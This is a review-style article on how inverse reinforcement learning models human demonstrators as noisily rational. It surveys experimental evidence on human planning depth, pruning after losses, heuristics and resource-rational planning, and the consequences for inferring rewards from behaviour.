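# How people depart from noisy rationality in sequential tasks, and what this means for learning rewards from their behaviour

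## The noisy-rationality assumption and what it predicts

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from a record of what a person did, such as the turns a driver took across a city. A reward function gives situations and actions numerical scores, and IRL looks for one under which the recorded behaviour makes sense. Engineers use IRL when they want a machine to serve preferences that are hard to write down. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the largest published application estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

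Behaviour alone does not reveal reward. A driver who takes the long way round may dislike motorways, or may not know the shortcut. To choose between such explanations, an IRL algorithm needs a demonstrator model, which is an assumed rule for how the demonstrator (the person whose behaviour it learns from) turns reward and beliefs into actions. The usual choice is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the person plans perfectly and then picks an action somewhat randomly, with better actions exponentially more likely.

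Few researchers believe that people are literally noisily rational. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, while most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms simply assume some form of noisy optimality. They expect every practical model of the demonstrator to be misspecified, meaning that the rule it assumes differs from how the person actually chooses. How much this matters depends on where the two differ, and finding the difference requires stating the assumption exactly.

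### Sequential tasks and long-run value

In a sequential task, each choice affects the situation in which the next is made. The standard formal description is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. For a driver, the states are road segments and the actions are the turns available at the next junction. Transition probabilities, p(s′|s,a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward r(s,a) scores each step, here mostly by penalising time and fuel use. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 percent of its full value.

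The immediate reward is a poor guide to a good turn, since a fast road may lead the wrong way. What the driver needs is the long-run value of each action, its Q-value:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum runs over possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. A turn is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, assuming the driver makes the best choice at every later junction. This is a form of the Bellman equation, which defines Q in terms of itself. A computer can solve it by starting from a guess and applying the equation repeatedly until the values barely change. A perfectly rational driver takes the action with the highest Q at every junction.

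### The softmax rule

Real drivers do not always take the best action. Noisy rationality accommodates this with a policy, meaning a probability for each action in each state, that follows the softmax formula:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow value. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always chooses the best action.

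Suppose a person faces three actions with long-run values of 10, 9 and 5. For several values of β, the table gives the probability of each action and the probability that the person takes the worst action on ten visits in a row.

| β | Action worth 10 | Action worth 9 | Action worth 5 | Worst action ten times running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
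| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00004 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

With β = 1, the person would take the worst action about once in 200 visits and would almost never take it ten times in a row. Lowering β makes such a run more likely, but even at β = 0, where the person chooses entirely at random, it would occur less than once in 50,000 attempts.

The odds of choosing one action over another are exp(β × the difference in their Q-values), so adding a constant to every Q-value doesn't change the choice probabilities. Doubling every reward and halving β doesn't change them either, so β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards.

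The formula predates IRL and goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 work on choice. Economists derived it differently. In their version, which Rawat and Rust trace to Daniel McFadden's work on single choices and Rust's later extension to sequences, the person makes no mistakes. Each option carries an extra payoff that the person sees and the researcher does not. If those hidden payoffs follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the person's perfectly rational choices look like softmax to the researcher. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recounts how other researchers derive the formula from limits on thinking. The same probabilities can therefore reflect error, private information or limits on thinking.

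A second version of the rule applies the exponential to whole trajectories, the complete sequences of states and actions, so that a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(β × its total reward). *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) compares the two versions using three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch and then fork. The trajectory rule gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action rule splits drivers evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50 percent and the two forking routes get 25 percent each. The paper counts this against the action-by-action rule, because equally good plans ought to be equally likely. But the trajectory rule sends two thirds of drivers down the shared stretch only because the road divides later. The economist Gérard Debreu raised the same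 problem in choice theory in 1960, objecting that Luce's rule gives an option a larger share when it comes in near-identical copies.

In practice the two versions can make similarly accurate predictions. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, then predicted routes for trips they had held back. The trajectory rule's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8 percent of the distance, compared with 77.3 percent for the action rule and 72.4 percent for simply predicting the fastest route. These results support noisy rationality reasonably well, but the drivers were professionals on streets they knew well, and predicting the fastest route was enough to achieve most of the overlap.

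### Running the rule backwards

The softmax rule predicts behaviour from a reward function, and IRL inverts it to infer the reward function from observed behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with Bayes' rule. They assign each candidate reward function a prior probability, solve the task under that candidate to get its Q-values, and use the softmax rule to compute the probability of the recorded actions. Multiplying this probability by the prior and normalising across candidates gives the candidate's posterior probability.

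The three-action example shows how strong this inference can be. One candidate reward function gives the actions long-run values of 10, 9 and 5, and a rival gives them values of 5, 9 and 10. With β = 1, each time the person takes the third action, the odds in favour of the rival grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. After ten such choices the factor is about 5 × 10²¹. Unless the prior overwhelmingly favoured the first reward function, the algorithm now assigns almost all probability to the rival, under which the third action is best. It does so even if the person prefers the first action and took the third out of habit or because they misread the task.

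Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same formula applies to many kinds of human feedback besides demonstrations. When a person picks the better of two robot trajectories, pushes a robot's arm aside or switches the robot off, a reward learner can treat the act as a softmax choice from a set of options. Any flaw in the formula therefore affects learning from these kinds of feedback as well as IRL from demonstrations.

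Psychologists use the same computation to model how people infer one another's goals. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposes that observers do this by inverting a model of rational planning, a theory known as inverse planning. In its simplest form, the probability of a goal given the actions is proportional to the goal's prior probability times the probability of the actions given the goal, which comes from softmax planning in a Markov decision process. Choosing β involves a compromise here too. Baker and colleagues note that a high value fits shortest paths very well and erratic paths very poorly, while a low value fits most paths moderately and none closely.

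IRL and inverse planning use the same mathematics but rest on different assumptions. IRL assumes that people's choices are noisily rational, while inverse planning assumes that observers expect other people's choices to be. That expectation could be mistaken, so evidence that people infer goals as a Bayesian model would is not evidence that their own choices are noisily rational.

### What the rule commits its user to

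Anyone who adopts the standard form of the rule takes on five claims about people, and an experiment can check each of them.

1. People plan over the full horizon. Q adds up rewards to the end of the task, and the randomness enters only at the moment of choice. The Pittsburgh road network had more than 300,000 segments, and the action rule credits each driver with the exact cost of the best route to the destination from every junction. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, object that human foresight is bounded and that its depth changes from one state to the next in the same person. Someone who looks three steps ahead will miss a large reward that lies four steps away, and will miss it every time.

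2. People have a correct model of the task. The transition probabilities inside Q are the real ones. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes the usual assumption as optimal behaviour plus decision noise, with respect to the true dynamics. Economists make the same assumption under the name of rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust call it a strong one. A driver who does not know that a bridge has closed violates it while planning flawlessly.

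3. Errors are independent across visits. Ramachandran and Amir state this openly: the person's policy never changes, so the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. In econometrics the counterpart is that the hidden payoffs are independent over time, which Rawat and Rust describe as a restrictive assumption driven by computational considerations. Independence entered that model because it made the sums tractable, and not because anyone had observed it.

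4. Errors become rarer as they cost more. With β = 1, the person in the example makes the one-point mistake about 55 times as often as the five-point mistake. Other demonstrator models drop this link. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists one in which the expert behaves rationally except for sparse deviations. A driver who now and then misses an exit, however long the detour, looks more like that than like softmax.

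5. β does not vary with the situation. Standard IRL treats all demonstrations as equally informative, as *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out. The same work supplies a case where this fails. A demonstrator first performs a task unprompted and later performs it again after an instruction to attend to features that the first round had neglected. For those features, the second round deserves a higher β. Learning causes similar trouble. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning or exploration, so an account of a learner must add something, such as value estimates that approach the truth over time.

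The assumptions of full-horizon planning and a correct task model concern how the person calculates Q. Independence, cost-sensitivity and a constant β concern how the person chooses an action given Q. Errors in calculating Q are harder for a reward learner to handle because adjusting β cannot account for them. Lowering β spreads probability over all the inferior actions according to their true value, whereas a person with a short horizon or a false belief errs in a particular direction.

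### Random error and systematic deviation

Most of the evidence about human planning depends on the difference between random errors and systematic deviations. If a wrong turn on Monday is a random error, it carries no information about what the person will do on Tuesday. A systematic deviation from the best action recurs whenever the situation does. *Human irrationality* (2021) expresses such deviations compactly as changes to the terms of the Bellman equation. Changing the discount factor can make the modelled person short-sighted, tilting the transition probabilities towards good outcomes makes them optimistic, and reshaping the reward can make them unusually averse to losses. Each of these people computes a Q that differs from the true one, and uses it every time they return to the same state.

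If mistakes are random and independent, and those that lose a lot of reward are rare, the best action will be the most frequent in the long run, so a reward learner with enough data will rank the actions correctly. When people deviate systematically, however, more data makes the learner's error worse. In the three-action example, ten more choices of the third action would square the odds in favour of the wrong reward function.

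Distinguishing independent errors from fixed habits requires repeated observations of the same person. Suppose 1,000 commuters each have a fixed habit: 727 always take the first route, 268 the second and 5 the third. Their pooled choices match the softmax prediction for β = 1 almost exactly, even though none of them chooses at random. A good fit to pooled frequencies therefore cannot show that errors are independent.

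Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, test that claim. They begin with a commuter who has three routes to work, of which B is the best, and who takes route A four days in a row. With the reward function known and fixed, the trajectory version of noisy rationality still predicts B on the fifth day with high confidence. They prove that, in general, once the current state is known, earlier actions do not change this rule's prediction of the next one.

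The next test used records of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The goal of the game is clear, so nobody had to infer the reward. In all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than chance. Some players returned to the same position several times in a game and made the same inferior move each time, while the model kept predicting a different one. Cross-entropy, the scoring measure, heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, so a repeated mistake is especially damaging to the model's score.

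An alternative model, which applies the exponential to whole policies instead of trajectories, did nearly as well as a model trained on separate data from human play. In the alternative model, a simulated person settles on a way of playing and keeps to it. It still assumes that people have an exponential preference for high reward, and Laidlaw and Dragan found that players were close enough to optimal for this to work. The failure in Overcooked therefore seems to come mostly from assuming that errors are independent, and only a little from assuming that people are roughly good at the game.

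Laidlaw and Dragan conclude that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. This conclusion goes further than their experiment, which tested predictions of single moves and did not infer any rewards. A model might predict a cook's next step poorly and still let us infer correctly that the cook wants to deliver soup.

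## How far ahead people search and which branches they drop

The Overcooked players may have repeated their mistakes because they always stopped thinking ahead at the same point. Over the past fifteen years, cognitive scientists have tried to measure how far ahead people think and which branches they leave out.

### Searching a tree of possible futures

Most models of human planning are versions of tree search, according to the review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026). The root of the tree is the present situation, and each available action is a branch leading to a new situation with branches of its own. A planner who searches the whole tree follows every branch to the end of the task and notes the rewards on the way. The planner then works backwards, keeping only the best branch at each fork and adding its value to the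 reward of the step that leads there. When the planner gets back to the root, every first action has a long-run value, which is its Q-value as defined by the Bellman equation.

*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. A player climbs a lattice of disks, each worth some points, by touching the disk to the upper left or upper right at each step. The first disk on the left is worth 16 points and the first on the right is worth 64. The left disk leads to one worth 81, while the best disk after the right one is worth 16. A player who looks one step ahead goes right and finishes with 80 points, while one who looks two steps ahead goes left and finishes with 97.

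A person's planning depth is the number of steps ahead they search before choosing. Searching each extra step takes much more computation, because a tree with K options at each of N steps contains K^N sequences. For example, eight choices between two options make 256 sequences, and four moves with thirty options each make 810,000.

People have to leave out most of any large decision tree. They can stop at a certain depth and ignore whatever lies beyond it. They can prune, dropping a branch as soon as it looks bad while searching others further. They can also roughly estimate the value of what lies beyond the point where they stop, based on experience or how the position looks. Many models combine these shortcuts.

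### Telling a short horizon from noise

All of the shortcuts change the Q-values that a person acts on, but researchers see only the choices, and a noisy full-horizon planner also chooses badly at times. In the lattice example, the full-horizon values are 97 for left and 80 for right. Softmax never gives right a higher probability than left, so no value of β fits a person who goes right on nine visits out of ten. With two options, then, a steady preference for the worse one is evidence against full-horizon softmax, but a weak preference for the better one is not.

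This argument assumes the rewards are known. A full-horizon planner who cared little about the 81-point disk would also go right. Experimenters can limit this problem by paying people stated amounts and testing whether distorted rewards fit the choices equally well. A reward learner has no such check because it has to infer the reward.

Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, compared a full and a shortened horizon while using softmax for both. Their players steered a figure through grid mazes towards a hidden exit, which was equally likely to lie under any of the black tiles. Looking into a room revealed all of its tiles at once, so the player had to decide in which order to inspect the rooms. The full-horizon model gives each possible next room an expected cost in steps:

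C = s + p·e + (1 − p)·C_next

Here s is the distance to where the room becomes visible, p is the chance that the exit is inside, e is the average remaining walk if it is, and C_next is the cost of the best continuation if it isn't. The limited-horizon model multiplies the last term by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rooms count for less.

Suppose a small room three steps to the left holds a fifth of the black tiles, and a large room four steps to the right holds the rest. The rooms are seven steps apart, and the exit is on average one step from where it comes into view. Going left first takes 9.6 steps on average, and going right first takes 6.4. With γ = 0.2 these figures become 4.5 and 5.1, so the player goes to the nearer but less promising room first in every such maze.

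Kryven and colleagues also tested planners that misjudge probabilities or the number of tiles, and one-step rules of thumb that involve no planning. In two experiments, planners with a limited horizon best explained how people departed from the optimal route. The results don't rule out distorted perception of numbers and probabilities as an additional cause.

A drawback of their method is that it can't distinguish people who overlook later rewards from people who care less about them. If a person stops searching with probability 0.2 at every step, a reward three steps away gets a weight of 0.8³, or 51 percent. Someone who searches the whole tree but discounts the future by 20 percent per step gives that reward the same weight, so the two people make the same choices.

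### Pruning after a large loss

The best-known evidence for pruning comes from *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012). In the experiment, 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. From each box, each key led to a fixed next box and won or lost a fixed sum. The volunteers first learned the map by practising until they could reach nine out of ten targets in a set number of moves. In the main task, they started from a random box, were told they had between two and eight moves, and tried to earn as much as possible. On half of the trials, they had to enter their last two to four moves in one go, which forced them to plan.

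Most moves paid −20, +20 or +140 pence, but a few carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. In the 140-pence group, some route that avoided the large losses was always as good as any route through them, so people could ignore every move after a large loss without earning less. In the other groups, the best route sometimes went through a large loss to reach a larger reward. Pruning at the loss then cost people money, most of all in the 70-pence group.

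Huys and colleagues fitted a series of models, all of which used softmax to turn values into choices. The simplest searched the whole tree and was therefore noisy rationality in its standard form. The next model could stop searching with some probability at any step. The pruning model had two stopping probabilities, one for moves with a large loss and one for all other moves:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1 − g) max Q(s′,a′)

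where g is the stopping probability for that kind of move. Take a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140. A full search values the pair at +40. With g = 0.2 the value falls to +12, and the route is still worth taking. With g = 0.5 it falls to −30, and the person turns down a profitable route.

The full-search model assigned the higher value to the option people chose in 77 percent of cases, and the best model did so in 91 percent. The best model combined pruning with a learned attraction to boxes that had paid well before, and it won a comparison that penalised models for extra parameters. The fitted stopping probability was higher after large losses than elsewhere for 14 of 15 people in the 70-pence group, 12 of 16 in the 100-pence group and 14 of 15 in the 140-pence group. Allowing the groups to differ did not improve the fit, so people apparently pruned about as much whether or not it cost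 them money. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex triggered by the loss itself, regardless of what pruning costs.

A full-horizon planner could behave the same way if it weighed losses more heavily than their face value. To reject a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 as firmly as someone who ignores the gain, it would have to value the loss at −240. An IRL algorithm that assumed full search would tend to infer this kind of exaggerated loss aversion. Huys and colleagues tested this explanation by fitting a separate weight for every amount. The full-search model still fitted poorly, and adding pruning improved the fit even with the weights free. Adding free weights to the best model did not help. People weighed the largest losses about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gains, but this explained only part of their avoidance.

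The learned attraction also caused a mistake. Moving from box 6 to box 1 cost 20 pence but let people collect 140 pence on the next move. People moved to box 1 about 90 percent of the time when they had at least two moves left. With only one move left, they could not reach the reward and the other key paid 20 pence, yet they still moved to box 1 on about 40 percent of trials. The pruning model without learned attraction did not predict this.

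Pruning does not appear in every task. Snider and colleagues looked for it in the lattice game by altering the disk values inside their simulated planners. Planners that sought only the large disks or avoided the small ones matched players' routes less well than planners that used the full range of sizes. The study had only six participants, including two of the researchers. Snider and colleagues suggest that players did not prune because they could see each disk's value directly, whereas earlier tasks had required people to learn values. Another difference is that even the smallest disk was worth a point, so no branch began with anything like a loss of 140 pence.

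### Less time, shallower search

Snider and colleagues designed the lattice game mainly to measure planning depth. Each lattice had twelve rows and scrolled down a touchscreen that showed up to seven rows at a time. Players saw the same 100 lattices at two speeds and with two penalties for missing a disk. The researchers arranged the disks so that players who planned to different depths would tend to take different routes.

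They described each simulated planner by its depth, d, and by the number of steps it takes before planning again, r. Frequent replanning lets a player use rows that have just come into view, but it requires more computation. Adding up every path to depth d once every r steps takes about

(d + 1) × 2^d / r

additions per step. At the higher speed, players scored about as well as a planner that looked two rows ahead and replanned at every step, or one that looked three rows ahead and replanned only when its plan ran out. These take 12 and about 11 additions per step. Snider and colleagues infer that people have a fixed budget of computation and can buy depth by replanning less often. At the lower speed the pairs were four rows with constant replanning, and five rows with replanning every three or four steps. The formula gives 80 additions for the first and between 48 and 64 for the second,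 so the budget explanation fits less neatly there.

Scores alone cannot distinguish a short horizon from noise, because a full-depth planner who makes occasional errors also scores below the maximum. The simulated planners in this comparison made no random errors. Individual moves are more informative. Each participant made between 326 and 382 moves that matched a planner's choice at exactly one depth, and the average depth on these moves was 3.3 rows at the low speed and 2.8 at the high speed.

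Reaction times also suggest that players searched only a limited number of rows ahead. Players took about a second per choice, with little change across the middle rows, and sped up near the end of the lattice. They began to speed up roughly when the number of remaining rows fell to their estimated search depth. Players who always searched everything on the screen should have started to speed up sooner. A softmax model of choices cannot account for this pattern because it does not predict how long a decision takes.

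Stopping early leaves a gap where the rest of the future should be. The model of Huys and colleagues counts this missing part as zero. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people fill it with a value learned from experience. In their "plan-until-habit" model, a person imagines the first k steps and then adds the learned value of the situation they reach:

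Q(s,a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1)r_(k−1) + γ^k Q_learned(s′,a′)

The learned value is an estimate that the person updates after each experience. Looking it up takes almost no effort, but the estimate can be out of date. With k = 0 the person relies entirely on experience, and with a large enough k they plan to the end of the task.

The experiment had thirty participants. Half had two seconds for each response, and half had only 700 milliseconds. Each trial had three stages. Participants first chose between two pictures, each of which led to its usual second-stage screen 70 percent of the time and to the other screen 30 percent of the time. They then made a second choice, which led to one of two end states with the same odds. There were four end states in all, and only one contained a point at any time. The point stayed there for about five trials on average before moving at random.

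Unusual transitions help distinguish the strategies. Suppose a player's first choice leads to its usual screen, the second choice leads to its unusual end state, and the player finds the point there. Someone who plans to the end should switch their first choice, because the other picture is now the better route to that end state. Someone who plans one step and then relies on learned values will credit the second-stage screen and repeat the first choice to get back there.

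Keramati and colleagues compared how often people repeated their first choice after a usual first transition and after an unusual one, giving equal weight to usual and unusual second transitions. A full planner should show no overall difference, because after either kind of first transition, one kind of second transition calls for repeating the choice and the other calls for switching. Noise weakens both tendencies but does not create a difference. Under the 700-millisecond limit, people showed a clear difference whether or not the previous trial had won a point. With two seconds, they showed a clear difference only when it had not.

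In both groups, the model that best fitted the first choice was a mixture of full planning and one-step planning with learned values. The share of one-step planning was larger under time pressure. A one-step planner that counted everything after the first stage as zero would have had no preference between the two pictures, because the first stage never gave a reward. However, the direct test of time pressure gave a mixed result. The one-step pattern was stronger in the hurried group after rewarded trials, but the groups did not differ after unrewarded ones.

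### Judging a position at a glance

Learned values help only when a situation comes up again. In a complex game most positions are new, so players need a way to judge them by their appearance. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a version of noughts and crosses played on a board of four rows and nine columns, where the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search.

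Their model scores a position by counting simple features, such as two or three pieces in a row with room to complete the four. It weights each count, adds up the player's features and subtracts the opponent's. To choose a move, it takes the line of play that currently looks best, extends it by one move, scores the resulting positions and prunes those that score much worse than the best. It then passes the scores back up the tree, assuming each side picks its own best move. It repeats these steps until the search stops at a random point, then plays the move with the highest score.

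People also miss things on the board. To represent these lapses, the model deletes random features before each move and searches without them. If it deletes the feature that marks a completed four in a row, it can prune a winning move and play something else. Unlike in softmax, the chance of such a serious error depends mostly on how often the model deletes features. The deletions are still random and independent from one move to the next, so the model does not account for mistakes that a player keeps repeating.

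Van Opheusden and colleagues had forty people play each other without a time limit, and the model correctly predicted 40.8 percent of the moves held back from fitting. They compared the model with 22 alternatives, some of which lacked one of its parts, and found that feature scores, tree search and overlooked features were all essential. Thirty people familiar with the game watched short sequences of moves and tried to tell the model's play from human play. They were right only 55.4 percent of the time.

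With perfect play from both sides, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, so the true values of the moves take only three levels. Full-horizon softmax must therefore give equal probability to all moves that preserve a draw, whatever β is. van Opheusden and colleagues tested an "oracle" that always makes a correct move and breaks ties at random, which is the limit of softmax as β goes to infinity. Their own model predicted people better. Lowering β would bring the oracle's error rate closer to people's, but moves with the same true value would still get equal probability.

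### Who plans deeper, and when

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether experts search further than beginners. In 1946 Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud and found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players, though the stronger players were better at reconstructing positions from memory. Kuperwajs and colleagues list later studies on both sides and note that nobody yet has a detailed model of how people plan in chess.

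Four-in-a-row is small enough to model but complex enough to reward deep planning. van Opheusden and colleagues had thirty people play five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a step per session, they overlooked fewer features, and their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points. According to the model, deeper planning raised playing strength by 36 points and fewer oversights raised it by 46, while slightly worse feature weights lowered it by about 7. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth grew by roughly one step over 100 games. Their feature weights also improved, though they had started out worse than the laboratory group's.

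Both groups played faster as they gained experience, so their deeper search did not come from taking longer over each move. Full-horizon softmax could describe the overall improvement as a rise in β, but this would not show that most of the gain came from two separate sources, one of which is a drop in errors that have little to do with how much value they lose.

People also differ in how they prune. In Huys and colleagues' experiment, participants with more symptoms of low mood were more likely to stop searching after a large loss, but not at other points. All were healthy volunteers with mild symptoms at most. Other researchers have given the four-in-a-row task to children and young adults, including 156 people aged 8 to 25 in *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning*.

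The same person may plan to different depths on different problems. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 65 people who each attempted at least 80 of 90 puzzles on their phones. Each puzzle showed a grid with up to eight gems, and the player had 60 seconds to trace a path through all of them without visiting any point twice. Players could solve some puzzles by always going to the nearest gem. In others, that strategy led to a dead end, and players needed a plan covering two to eight gems. The study therefore measures depth in gems rather than single moves.

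Eluchans and colleagues compared each player's path up to the first time they backtracked with the paths of eight planners, which considered from one to eight gems at a time. In every group of puzzles, the planner with the minimum depth the puzzles required matched people most often. A model that adjusted its depth to the puzzle also did better than any model with a fixed depth. People seemed to plan only as far as they needed to, which is relevant to whether they weigh the benefits of thinking against the effort it takes.

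These planners were almost free of noise. With random errors added, the model with adjustable depth was no longer distinguishable from a planner that always considered eight gems, which is a full horizon because no puzzle had more than eight. The experiment therefore does not rule out full-horizon planning with random errors.

The evidence does count against softmax as a description of those errors, because a rule that picks the next step at random with some fixed probability, and otherwise follows the plan, fitted better on every puzzle. Under that rule, a serious error is as likely as a minor one. The best-fitting error rate also rose with the depth that a puzzle required, so a single rate would not have fitted all the puzzles.

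Between gems, the players also consistently favoured points with many well-connected neighbours, even when these lay off the shortest path. Eluchans and colleagues used seven measures to predict which points people would visit, and the shortest path did worst. A full-horizon softmax that penalises each step would predict a preference for shorter routes. But players scored for time left on the clock and not for short paths, so a detour that kept options open may have been sensible.

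People can also change how far ahead they plan during a single task. *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* (Ott, Marković and colleagues, 2020) found that people relied on simple heuristics when a deadline was far away and planned ahead more as it came closer. Fewer steps remain near a deadline, so full planning becomes feasible. A softmax planner with a full horizon and a β that rose over time would also make better choices towards the end, but it could not reproduce an early habit of favouring one particular inferior option.

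People may need very little search in unfamiliar games. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) contrasts the shallow search of people new to a game with that of an expert model, which looks about five moves ahead. The expert model's search settings come from the four-in-a-row players, who had practised for hours.

### Can a fitted model reveal depth?

Planning can't be observed directly, which Kuperwajs and colleagues call a core challenge for the field. Most researchers infer its depth by fitting a model to people's choices and reading off a parameter. If the model is wrong in some other respect, the error may bias the depth estimate. For example, a player who recognises a pattern that wins in three moves makes the same move as one who has searched three moves ahead. If the model's features don't include that pattern, the fit may overestimate how deeply the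 first player searched.

van Opheusden and colleagues found that they could distinguish planning depth from feature weights for the features in their model, and that the effect of expertise survived changes to the model's design. They concede that people may use features that the model lacks. Later work shows that the model was incomplete. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* describes networks trained on a very large set of games to estimate the noise ceiling, the best accuracy that any model could reach given how inconsistent people are. Where a network predicts moves better than the cognitive model does, the model is missing a regularity. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, this approach has already led to additions such as a bias in opening moves and adjustments to endgame play.

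Evidence other than the choices themselves weakens the objection. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each person's moves, then used the size of its search tree to predict how long that person would think. The average correlation with actual response times was 0.35. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares the model visited during its search resembled the squares players looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. These correlations are moderate, and a player might look at a good square without searching. But the model had not been fitted to response times or eye movements, and a rule that only maps true values to choices makes no prediction about either.

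Changing the time limit is a stronger test because the experimenter controls it. When thirty people played four-in-a-row with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, estimated depth rose with the limit, as it should if it tracks the amount of search, but their play did not improve. According to the fitted model, players overlooked more features at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper search. Because this explanation relies on the model being tested, the experiment supports the depth measure less firmly than an improvement in play would have.

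Brain recordings may eventually provide another check on how far ahead people search. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a slow, step-by-step simulation that takes about 800 milliseconds per state. At that pace, the participants whom Keramati and colleagues put under time pressure would have had time for at most one step. The recordings also show much faster sequences, with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps. It is not yet clear what role the slow and fast sequences each play in planning.

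It is hard to estimate exactly how far ahead people search. The four-in-a-row model estimates that most players search four to six moves ahead, which is more than players report and more than several earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons to treat these estimates with caution. Noise accumulates along each line of play, so the model plans later moves only loosely. The model also often continues to search after its decision has settled, whereas people tend to stop. When the researchers added a rule that ends the search once the decision is unlikely to change, the depth estimates fell. They could not determine the rule's threshold from players' choices alone, but depth increased with expertise across the range of thresholds they tried.

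## Planning as a trade-off between reward and thinking costs

People searched further in four-in-a-row when they had more time, and in the gem puzzles of Eluchans and colleagues they mostly planned as deeply as each puzzle required. Anyone building a reward learner for a new task needs to know which shortcuts people will take, and can't work this out just from a list of shortcuts seen in old tasks. Researchers use resource-rational analysis to try to predict them. They work out which way of thinking would best balance reward against the time and effort it takes, then check whether people think that way.

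Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe the procedure in five steps. First, the researcher states the problem that a mental ability solves, such as finding the most rewarding route. Second, the researcher lists the operations the mind could use, such as imagining one more step, and gives each a cost. Third, the researcher derives the strategy that best balances reward and cost using only those operations. Fourth, the researcher compares the strategy's predictions with what people do. Fifth, where the two disagree, the researcher revises the description of the problem or the assumed operations and costs, and derives the strategy again.

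The best strategy is the one that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the thinking

The cost covers the time and mental resources that the person could have spent on something else. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people have already acquired good strategies for most situations through evolution, learning and development, and that many of these strategies are simple rules. They expect the strategies to fall short of the optimum, because people have limited experience of any environment. They don't suppose that people solve the maximisation in their heads, which would often take more thought than the original problem.

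One such rule is satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of a person choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the remaining five. An observer who assumed the person had compared all seven might conclude that the person had no interest in a larger prize.

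### Whether to look at one more step

Planning is harder to analyse than a single choice because each thought affects what is worth thinking about next. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, therefore treat planning as a Markov decision process in its own right. A state is what the planner knows so far, which is the part of the decision tree they have already examined. At each point the planner can examine one more node, meaning one more possible future situation, or stop and act on the best plan found. Examining a node costs λ points. The planner's total for the task is

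reward from the chosen plan − λ × number of nodes examined

and the optimal strategy maximises the expected value of this total. The value of a computation is the amount by which the expected total rises if the planner carries it out and then continues optimally, compared with stopping at once.

Suppose a planner has found a route worth 5 points. A second route is worth 0 points so far and has one unexamined node, which holds −10, −5, +5 or +10 with equal probability. The node is worth 0 on average, so a planner who stops now takes the first route. Looking at the node improves the result only if it holds +10, when the planner switches and gets 10 points. The expected reward after looking is

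¼ × 10 + ¾ × 5 = 6.25

which is 1.25 more than stopping now would bring. If λ is 0.5, the value of the computation is 0.75 and the planner should look. If λ is 2, the planner should stop, even though this means missing a route worth 10 points in a quarter of such cases.

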